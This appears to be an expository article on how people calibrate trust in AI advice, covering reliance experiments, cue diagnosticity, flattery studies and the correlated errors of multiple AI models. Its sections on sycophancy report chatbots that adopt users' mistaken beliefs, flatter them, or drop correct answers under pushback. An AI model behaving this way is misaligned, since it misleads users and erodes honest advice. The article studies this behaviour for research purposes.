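# Trust calibration in human reliance on AI advice: why the same cue can raise trust in one context and erode it in another

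## Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a source of advice and how often that source is right. The idea comes from automation research, in which psychologists and engineers studied pilots, ships' crews and plant operators who had to decide when to leave a task to a machine. Anyone who asks a chatbot about a symptom, a contract or a line of code faces the same decision. Usually they cannot check the answer directly, so they rely on cues. A cue is anything a user can observe and take as a sign of whether advice is right, such as confident wording, an explanation, or a second system that gives the same answer. Some cues are diagnostic, which means they appear at different rates with right and wrong advice. Even a cue that feels convincing is no evidence of whether the advice is right if it appears equally often with both.

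### How trust, reliance and trustworthiness come apart

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, gives the definition that most later work starts from. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which with advice means whether the person follows or overrides it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, how good its advice actually is for a given task. The same chatbot can be trustworthy for translating a menu but not for working out a drug dose.

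Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A driver who has little trust in a navigation app may still follow it in a strange city late at night, and a cook who trusts a meat thermometer completely may not use it because it is a nuisance to wash. Similarly, Lee and See describe industrial operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but do not have time to switch it on.

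Trust and reliance seem to diverge among students who use AI for coursework. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews and think-aloud sessions in which students criticised AI systems for invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on them heavily. The students had high trust in human experts but relied on them little, apparently because social barriers made the experts harder to approach. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show that people's answers to a questionnaire about trust could be a very poor guide to what they do.

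Reliance can also fail to track trustworthiness when people don't learn whether the advice they received was correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. The chatbot was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a good record went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

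### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit a system.

Calibration concerns the level. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones. Suppose one symptom checker is right 60% of the time and another 95%, but a user expects the first to be right 75% of the time and the second 80%. The user's trust has poor resolution because a 35-point difference in accuracy produces only a 5-point difference in trust.

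Specificity concerns what a person's trust applies to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts some functions of a system more than others. With high temporal specificity, their trust rises and falls as changes in the situation make the system more or less capable.

Good calibration overall can hide poor specificity. For example, a chatbot might be right on 98% of geography questions and 62% of tax questions, and a user might ask equal numbers of each. If the user expects it to be right 80% of the time, that expectation matches the average exactly but is far too low for geography questions and far too high for tax questions. For single answers, resolution and specificity become what researchers call discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, which a person can lack entirely while being perfectly calibrated on average.

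The standard terms for the behaviour that follows from badly matched trust come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote about automation in general. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to decide badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people left working with it. Lee and See give cases of both misuse and disuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

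Disuse can be reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, which are more likely when designers ignore how rare the hazard is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal checks. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, there will be about a hundred false alarms for every true one. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding to real experience, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

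Two tendencies lie behind such behaviour. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system because it is automated, using its output instead of looking for information oneself. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Researchers have documented both, so it isn't safe to assume that people generally show either one towards AI. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion, at least for chatbots and reasoning puzzles.

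### How experiments measure reliance

Most evidence on reliance comes from two-step experiments, in which participants answer a question alone, then see the advice and give a final answer. Psychologists had long used this design, called the "judge-advisor system", to study advice between people. The Jones study is a conversational version. Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with the adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

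Researchers ask for a first answer because a person whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed the advice or may have thought the same all along. They can see the person choose between the two answers only when the first answer differs from the advice.

In the one-step variant, the advice appears together with the question, and the participant answers once. This is closer to much real work, where people don't record their own judgement before seeing the advice. It also avoids a problem that Schoeffer and colleagues raise about the two-step design, which is that people may cling to their first answer because they have already committed to it. But the researcher can't tell what the participant would have answered without the advice. The two-step design has become the norm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate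 reliance and found the two-step procedure in 20 and the one-step procedure in 4, with some papers using both. In 20 of the 22 papers, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so researchers know much less about professionals doing their own jobs.

Either design lets researchers sort decisions by whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is avoiding both.

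### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 75. Because each case has only two possible answers, anyone who overrides wrong advice gets the right answer. Three people use the system. The first always follows its advice, the second follows it in 76 cases chosen with some skill, and the third follows it in 76 cases chosen at random.

| User | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
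|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Selective | 66 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 81 |
| Random | 57 | 19 | 18 | 6 | 63 |

The random user's figures are averages. The selective user and the random user rely on the AI equally often, but their scores differ by 18 points. The gap could be wider, because a person who follows 76 pieces of advice from this system can score anywhere from 51 to 99, depending on which 76 they follow. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point with ten decisions and an AI that is right in seven. People who follow seven of its recommendations can get 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the decisions right.

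So a user's level of reliance can match the AI's accuracy, 76 against 75 here, even when their judgement is very poor. A rise in accuracy doesn't show better judgement either. Suppose a designer adds a reassuring cue to the interface, and the random user now follows 90 pieces of advice instead of 76, still picked at random. The expected score rises from 63 to 70, although the user has learned nothing about when the AI is wrong.

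The random user also shows how the usual terms, over-reliance and under-reliance, can conflict. Of this person's 37 errors, 19 come from following wrong advice and 18 from overriding right advice, so over-reliance looks like the slightly bigger problem. Yet the person would gain 12 points by following the AI every time, which suggests under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction across published studies. They resolve it by measuring how often people side with the AI separately from how well they choose when to do so.

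### What poor discrimination costs

People often keep a human in charge of the final decision, assuming the human will catch the machine's mistakes. If that worked reliably, a person with an AI should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Human-AI pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07).

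The average combines gains and losses. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair tended to beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the figures were 73%, 81% and 90%, respectively.

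The hotel result means that for every 100 reviews, people overrode about four more pieces of right advice than wrong advice, so they would have done better if they had always followed the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. That is plausible, but the pooled data do not test it, and part of the pattern is probably arithmetic, because careless overrides lower accuracy more when the person is weaker relative to the AI.

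The experiments in that analysis are now dated, since most used simple classifiers and none is later than mid-2023. The same team has repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find papers and extract results, and reruns as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = -0.35). The shortfall is estimated from far fewer effect sizes than the gain, 171 out of 1,955, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Removing outlying experiments shrinks it to -0.20. The results also vary enormously between experiments, so neither average is a good guide to a particular workplace. Still, the shortfall also appears with generative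 AI, so it is hard to blame on the weak AI systems of the early 2020s.

However, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Together they did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have long overtaken it, so these percentages are out of date. The contrast with a 2021 dataset may be more durable. In that dataset, 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply, and people with the AI did worse than people alone on every item that the AI got wrong.

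Conversation may help people find the errors, perhaps because they can ask questions and see where the reasoning fails. But the AI in those conversations was meant to help. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where the chatbot argued for an assigned answer, conversation was also much more persuasive than a one-line hint. Participants who got no feedback followed the chatbot about as readily when it had always been wrong as when it had always been right.

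## How a cue changes trust, and why its effect can reverse

People who never find out whether advice was right can judge it only by cues. Psychologists studied the same problem long before AI, in how people judge one another. People can't see how sociable or intelligent a stranger is, so they judge it from the stranger's clothes, talk and manner. In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to describe such judgements. In this model, a set of visible cues lies like a lens between the hidden quality and the observer's judgement. Each cue is connected to the quality strongly, weakly or not at all, and the observer gives each cue some weight. The judgement is accurate when the weights match the connections.

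Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* In their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the hidden quality is how trustworthy a system is, and the judgement is how trustworthy the user thinks it is. That judgement then influences the user's trust. For the judgement to match the system's actual trustworthiness, a cue must be relevant and available, and the user must detect it and use it properly. These four conditions come from research on judging personality.

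### Where trust can go wrong

A cue is relevant if it varies with how good the system is. Test results on the user's own task are highly relevant, while brand popularity is much less so. People tend to trust human-like systems more, but human-likeness may not be relevant at all, since a designer can give any system a name and a friendly voice. If a cue is irrelevant, a user who notices it more often or gives it more weight will judge the system less accurately.

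Relevant cues may also be unavailable. The quality of a system's training data could be very informative, but users can rarely see it. Even when a company publishes such information, users may not notice it because the link is inconspicuous or they are in a hurry.

Finally, users can see a relevant cue but give it the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which lay people's views of a system depended more on a few of their own experiences than on large-scale tests. Other studies found that people gave more weight to errors at the start of an interaction than to later ones.

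How to correct a wrong assessment depends on which step failed. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, and two people who both want at least 90% accuracy. Suppose the maker publishes only an overall figure of 92%. A user with dark skin who reads it will conclude that the system is good enough. That conclusion is wrong, but the user has made sensible use of the available information. Schlicker and colleagues would call this assessment justified but inaccurate. Publishing the two figures separately would help, but training the user would not.

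Some cues come from other people, such as a colleague's recommendation or a certificate. These save effort but depend on the standards of whoever produced them. A novice might accept a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, because it beats the novice's own judgement, while an expert might need 95%. The novice's honest recommendation could then mislead the expert.

The model is a conceptual framework that Schlicker and colleagues did not test in an experiment. They also leave open how people combine several cues, though they suspect that people do not simply add them up and that the order and combination matter. Sun and Wang's experiment, described below, suggests that two cues that each help trust may harm it together.

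### Rules of thumb and careful thought

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, draw on theories of persuasion to distinguish two ways people use a cue they have noticed. In systematic processing, a user examines the content, for example by reading an explanation and asking whether it supports the answer. In heuristic processing, the cue triggers a rule of thumb, such as "if it can explain itself, it probably knows what it is talking about". People tend to fall back on rules of thumb when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the content closely.

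The cues people use to judge credibility can be superficial. In one survey of 2,500 people that Liao and Sundar describe, participants judging a website's credibility mentioned the look of its design more often than any other feature. AI systems offer more cues than websites do, including their answers, information about how they work, and the way users interact with them.

People don't have time to examine everything, so they have to rely on rules of thumb, which work well as long as the cue stays relevant. But anyone who knows the rule can exploit it. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend what they call "expensive cues", which take effort or resources for the maker of a system to produce. A polished interface is easy to produce for good and bad systems alike, but a bad system would find it harder to pass a demanding outside audit, so passing one would be a better sign of quality.

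### How much evidence a cue carries

The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic a cue is:

P(cue given right advice) ÷ P(cue given wrong advice)

To update, the user multiplies the odds that the advice is right by the ratio. A cue with a ratio above 1 should therefore raise the user's belief that the advice is right, and one with a ratio below 1 should lower that belief. If the ratio is exactly 1, the cue is not evidence and the belief should stay the same.

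Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, so the odds that it is right are 70 to 30 before the user sees any cue. The cue is that the assistant agrees with what the user already thought.

In setting A, the assistant works out its answer without knowing the user's opinion, and the user knows the subject fairly well. The assistant agrees with the user in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Agreement therefore doubles the odds that the answer is right, from 70:30 to 140:30, or a probability of about 82%.

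In setting B, the assistant hears the user's opinion first and tends to adopt it, and the user is often mistaken. The assistant now agrees with the user on 60% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, because most of the wrong answers come from adopting the user's mistake. The ratio of these two rates is two-thirds, so agreement lowers the probability that the answer is right to about 61%.

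| Out of 100 answers | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that agree with the user | 56 of 70 | 42 of 70 |
| Wrong answers that agree with the user | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 2 | 0.67 |
| Chance that the advice is right if it agrees | 82% | 61% |
| Chance that the advice is right if it disagrees | 44% | 90% |

Suppose a user learns in setting A how agreement relates to accuracy, and then moves to setting B. The user will give agreeing advice an 82% chance of being right when it is right 61% of the time, so they overtrust it by about 21 points. The error is bigger when the assistant disagrees. The user gives that advice a 44% chance of being right, but it is right 90% of the time.

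Yet the assistant agrees in 69 of the 100 cases in setting B and disagrees in 31, so the user's average belief is about 70%, which matches the assistant's accuracy. As with the geography and tax questions earlier, someone who looked only at the average would miss the problem.

The example also shows that a cue's ratio depends on the combination of system, user and questions. Some cues help users judge a system but not single answers. A certificate or a published accuracy figure accompanies every answer, right or wrong, so its ratio is 1. The user may learn from it that the system is right 70% of the time, but not which answers are wrong.

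### Agreement that carries no evidence

Agreement can also feel like confirmation when it provides no evidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users and flatter them. They imagine a person who sees some initial data and settles on a hypothesis, with a probability that depends on how well the data support it. The person then tells a chatbot the hypothesis and asks for more evidence.

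An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and gives examples of how the world really works, so the person's beliefs move towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit h*. Batista and Griffiths average over all the hypotheses that people might have chosen and all the examples, d₁, that they might then have received, and show that

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, each hypothesis is exactly as probable after the conversation as before it, because the examples only reflect what people already believed. But each person sees example after example that fits their own hypothesis, and if they take these for independent evidence, they become more and more certain. This can happen without wishful thinking, since even a perfectly logical person would make the same mistake if they were wrong about where the examples came from.

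Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment with 557 people, who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another set from GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. When the sets instead came from a fixed list of random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the ordinary chatbot, only 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as an openly sycophantic one. The task is a hard test because the true rule is broader than most people's first guess, which is when confirming examples mislead most.

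### Four causes of reversal

A cue can raise trust in one setting and lower it in another for at least four reasons.

Sometimes the evidence itself has changed, as it did between settings A and B. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of software that identifies viruses and becomes less accurate as the viruses mutate. A performance figure that was once a good cue then becomes misleading, so they suggest putting expiry dates on such figures. Agreement between two AI systems is also weaker evidence when they share the same errors. In these cases, people should adjust their trust rather than keep their old habits.

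People may also draw different conclusions about what produced the cue. Praise from an editor who has read a manuscript is encouraging, but the same words from a company selling publishing packages are a reason to be careful. Users of an AI assistant have to guess whether it agrees because their argument is good or because its makers trained it to please, and they can mistake either one for the other.

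An explanation's effect also depends on what answer the user expected. A user who gets the expected answer may ignore the explanation, while one who gets a surprising answer may read it for reassurance or for a reason to reject the answer.

The remaining cause is how much thought the user gives the cue. A list of ten references may impress a user who only glances at it, but a user who opens them and finds that two don't support the answer will trust the answer less. Effort and workload affect which of these happens.

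Of the four causes, only a change in the evidence alters how informative the cue is. The other three can change trust while the accuracy of the advice stays the same, so an experiment that finds a reversed effect doesn't establish that either group of users was better calibrated. The causes can also work together. Surprise often makes people think harder, and both seem to have played a part in an early experiment on transparency.

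### Transparency in peer grading

Kizilcec (2016) got the idea for *How Much Information?* from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students complained but calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction. They became upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades side by side.

To test this, Kizilcec used an online course in which students graded one another's essays and an algorithm corrected the grades for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners, who had also graded their own essays, to see one of three versions of the results page. The first gave only the final grade, the second added a paragraph on how the algorithm corrected for bias, and the third also listed the raw peer grades and the corrections. Learners then answered four questions, which Kizilcec averaged into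 a trust score from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if they had given themselves over two points more than they received.

| What learners saw | Trust, disappointed learners | Trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Transparency had no significant effect overall (p = 0.42), but its effect depended on whether learners were disappointed (p = 0.035). Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did when they saw only the grade. The gap disappeared when learners saw the explanation and returned when they saw the raw grades.

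Kizilcec suggests that people who get what they expected have little reason to study the details, whereas those who get a disappointing grade look for a justification, which a fair procedure provides. The raw grades may have undone this effect by confusing people, who rated their understanding lower in the fullest version than in the middle one, or by drawing attention back to the disappointing result.

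This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 103 learners were split into six groups, averaging about 17 people each. Kizilcec tested the gap between disappointed and other learners within each version, but did not report a direct test of the rise from 3.02 to 3.72. The gap closed partly because trust among the other learners was 0.48 points lower with the explanation than without it. Kizilcec treats this as no change, but a real drop is hard to rule out with groups this small. One of the four trust questions asked how well learners understood the grading, which an explanation would improve whether or not it affected trust.

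The experiment is dated and involved a statistical correction rather than a modern AI system, but it is still a useful example because all three versions used the same grading algorithm. The explanation was equally true of accurate and inaccurate grades, so it could not help learners tell whether their own grade was right. If it restored trust, it did so both for learners whose grades were unfairly low and for those who had overrated their essays.

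### Agreement with and without flattery

The reversal that Sun and Wang (2025) report in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* seems to depend on what users think lies behind a cue. Their 224 participants discussed driverless cars with a chatbot built on the now outdated GPT-4o. The chatbot gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then shifted towards that opinion for half the participants and kept giving both sides for the other half. Within each half, its tone was either complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral.

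Sun and Wang asked participants to rate how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7. Shifting towards the user made it seem more authentic when its tone was neutral (4.09, against 3.71 for staying balanced), but less authentic when its tone was complimentary (3.55, against 4.03). The interaction was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variance.

Participants' comments suggest why. One user of the neutral, agreeing chatbot thought it agreed because their points were good. Among users of the complimentary, agreeing one, 26 were sceptical, and one compared it to a "yes man". The flattery apparently revealed a motive that the neutral tone hid. If so, the neutral version is more dangerous, because it adapted to users just as much but fewer of them noticed.

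The effect on trust itself is less certain. Sun and Wang found the reversal in authenticity and used a statistical model to estimate how much of it carried over to trust. This indirect effect was significant, but they do not report that overall trust reversed. Other effects worked in the opposite direction. Agreement made people less irritated and defensive, compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social partner, and both of these effects were associated with higher trust. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

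### What newer work on flattery adds

Several larger studies have since examined flattery and trust, with mixed results. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models when discussing personal conflicts, even though these models made them more convinced that they were right. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for response style, whereas style determined the result in Sun and Wang's study.

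The amount of flattery and the topic may explain part of the difference. For *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote responses to conflicts at five levels, from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to gushing. About 500 people rated the responses to work conflicts, and another 500 rated those to personal conflicts. Trust rose from critical to neutral or mildly supportive responses, then fell as the praise became excessive. The fall was clearest for work conflicts and milder for some personal conflicts. People may therefore accept more flattery when they want comfort than when they want a task done. But the participants were reading about other people's problems, and flattery may be easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else.

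Flattery also combines several cues. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire with 877 participants and found three components. Excitement was associated with favourable views of a chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations. These are correlations, but they suggest that two studies of "sycophancy" could get opposite results because their chatbots flattered in different ways.

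None of this shows whether trust follows accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026) come closer in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas and first tested how well each one kept to the right answer when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one. An "objective" persona, told to put accuracy before agreement, ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions, 44.7% for a mildly sycophantic persona and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one. On ordinary questions without pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

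They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the personas. The objective persona, which was the least likely to change its position, got an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, against 4.26 for the ordinary model. Neither sycophantic persona's rating differed significantly from the ordinary model's, even though the ordinary model usually kept its position and one of the sycophantic personas almost always gave in.

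Participants had little chance to notice, however, because they were discussing opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with no right answer to check. Naveed and Fain also can't say whether people disliked the objective persona's disagreement or its manner. Disagreement alone does seem to lower trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed participants' views got an average trust rating of 4.56, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced them and 5.49 for one that gave a balanced view.

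Flattery may be less effective when it involves factual errors. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, a chatbot gave false answers to match what users seemed to believe. People relied on it only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less than before. This is consistent with agreement raising trust mainly when people cannot check the answer.

But people who ignore an AI because it flatters them can also lose useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The AI used flattering language and offered more arguments for whatever the user was already inclined to do. Most of the experts they surveyed expected its advice to push people further towards their first inclination. On average it moved them away from it, and where there was a correct answer, people became more accurate. The shift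 away from first inclinations was weaker when the AI was made more sycophantic.

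## What agreement among AI systems is worth as evidence

A chatbot that agrees with its user may just be adapting to what the user said. Two AI systems that answer a question separately can't adapt to each other, so their agreement looks like better evidence. The more often they make the same mistakes, the weaker that evidence is.

### Independent advisers

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each adviser is right 80% of the time. Each adviser's answer has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20, or 4. If the advisers' errors are independent, meaning that one adviser's mistake does not make another's more likely, the ratios multiply. When three advisers agree, the odds that they are right are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. When ten agree, the odds are about a million to 1.

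The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, rests on the same reasoning. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. People who poll several AI models usually hope for this effect, but the theorem assumes that the models' answers are independent of one another.

### Counting correlated opinions

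Suppose *n* forecasters have errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of each pair have correlation *r*. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of *m* independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent opinions among *n* falls from *n* when they are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated. For a correlation *r* between these extremes, it can't exceed 1/*r*, however many opinions someone collects.

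Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Three opinions therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones, and an unlimited number of similar models would count as 1.3. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, at which three opinions count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones.

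The correlation of 0.77 comes from models that are now out of date, and it probably overstates how much they share. Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If two forecasters separately and sensibly give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 60 points in the same direction. Some of the correlation would therefore appear between any two forecasters.

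*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a larger and newer panel, though it still included GPT-4o. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of items, the majority vote did worse than the best member.

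All nine models on the panel agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent, equally accurate judges would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. Unanimity was still a useful cue, because the panel's verdict was right on only about 63% of the remaining items. The models were unanimous on about 40% of the items the panel got right and 10% of those it got wrong, so seeing a unanimous verdict should have roughly quadrupled a user's odds that it was right.

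Voting can help even when the effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge.

### When unanimity can lower belief

The effective number describes how precise an average is, but not how belief should change as more advisers agree. Correlation can have a stranger effect on that change in belief. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this effect with a Roman pot found in Britain. A test for a trace element distinguishes British clay from Italian clay but is wrong 30% of the time, so a laboratory repeats it. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

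The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. After five, each further positive result lowers that probability towards 50%. A test that is wrong 30% of the time should have produced a negative result by then, so an unbroken run of positives suggests that the pot is contaminated.

The same can happen with AI advisers. Suppose again that the two answers are equally likely and that each adviser is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. But now there is a 5% chance of a shared fault, such as an error in a source they all learned from, which makes them all give the same answer whether or not it is true. After *n* advisers have all said yes, the odds that yes is right are

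(0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.5) : (0.95 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.5)

| Advisers, all agreeing | Belief with no shared fault | Belief with a 5% risk of a shared fault | Chance that the fault has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 5% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 94% | 9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 84% | 33% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 59% | 82% |

Twenty sound advisers would all give the right answer only about 1% of the time, because at least one would nearly always make a mistake. If they share the fault, they agree every time. Agreement among all twenty is therefore much better evidence that they share the fault than that their answer is right.

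In this model, a single dissenter would rule out the fault. If nine advisers say yes and one says no, the odds for yes are 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1 (over 99.99%), compared with a probability of 84% when all ten agree. With only three advisers, a two-to-one split is weaker evidence than unanimity, leaving belief at 80% rather than 94%.

This fault is fairly mild because it produces the right answer half the time. If it were a common misconception that always produced the wrong answer, belief in the advisers' shared answer would fall from 89% after three agreed to 67% after ten and 18% after twenty.

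Gunn and colleagues also applied their analysis to police line-ups. They estimated from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that in a biased line-up every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

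In a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to a news report of this result. According to the report, as more witnesses agree, their chance of being correct falls until it is no better than a random guess. Gelman pointed out that the paper contained no data on line-ups, and he suspected that the conclusion depended heavily on an assumption of independence. He accepted, though, that the mathematics was interesting and had some relevance to real problems.

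The objection is fair, because belief falls all the way to chance only if the fault affects every witness and leaves no information in their answers. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the police might run a line-up properly for some witnesses and badly for others. They also show that if faulty tests still carry a little information, belief falls for a while and then rises back towards certainty. But even a small risk of a shared fault still limits how much a handful of agreeing answers can prove. In the table, belief peaks at three or four advisers.

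The larger numbers matter more for AI than for crime because few crimes have twenty witnesses, while anyone can ask twenty models the same question, or ask one model fifty times.

### Why some dissent can be reassuring

The philosopher Dellsén makes a related argument about scientists in *Consensus versus Unanimity*. About 97% of the climate papers that took a position on whether humans are causing global warming agreed that they are. Dellsén argues that for a layperson this is plausibly stronger evidence than 100% agreement would have been.

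The argument compares two explanations of how experts came to agree on a theory. Either they judged it at least partly for themselves, or a majority formed and nearly everyone else adopted its view uncritically, which Dellsén calls groupthink. Under groupthink, the later endorsements add no evidence because those experts would have joined the majority anyway. Groupthink would normally produce unanimity, so unanimity is evidence of groupthink, which weakens the case for the theory. But unanimity also means that more experts endorse the theory, which strengthens the case, so the net effect depends on which of the two is larger.

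In Dellsén's example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The evidence for the theory is then strongest when 95 experts accept it, and acceptance by all 100 is only about as convincing as acceptance by 86.

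More generally, suppose that experts who think for themselves almost never come close to agreeing on a false theory. Consensus with some dissent (C) is then stronger evidence than unanimity (U) exactly when

P(C | true, no groupthink) / P(U | true, no groupthink) > P(C | groupthink) / P(U | groupthink)

In other words, dissent must be relatively more typical of independent experts judging a true theory than of experts following the crowd.

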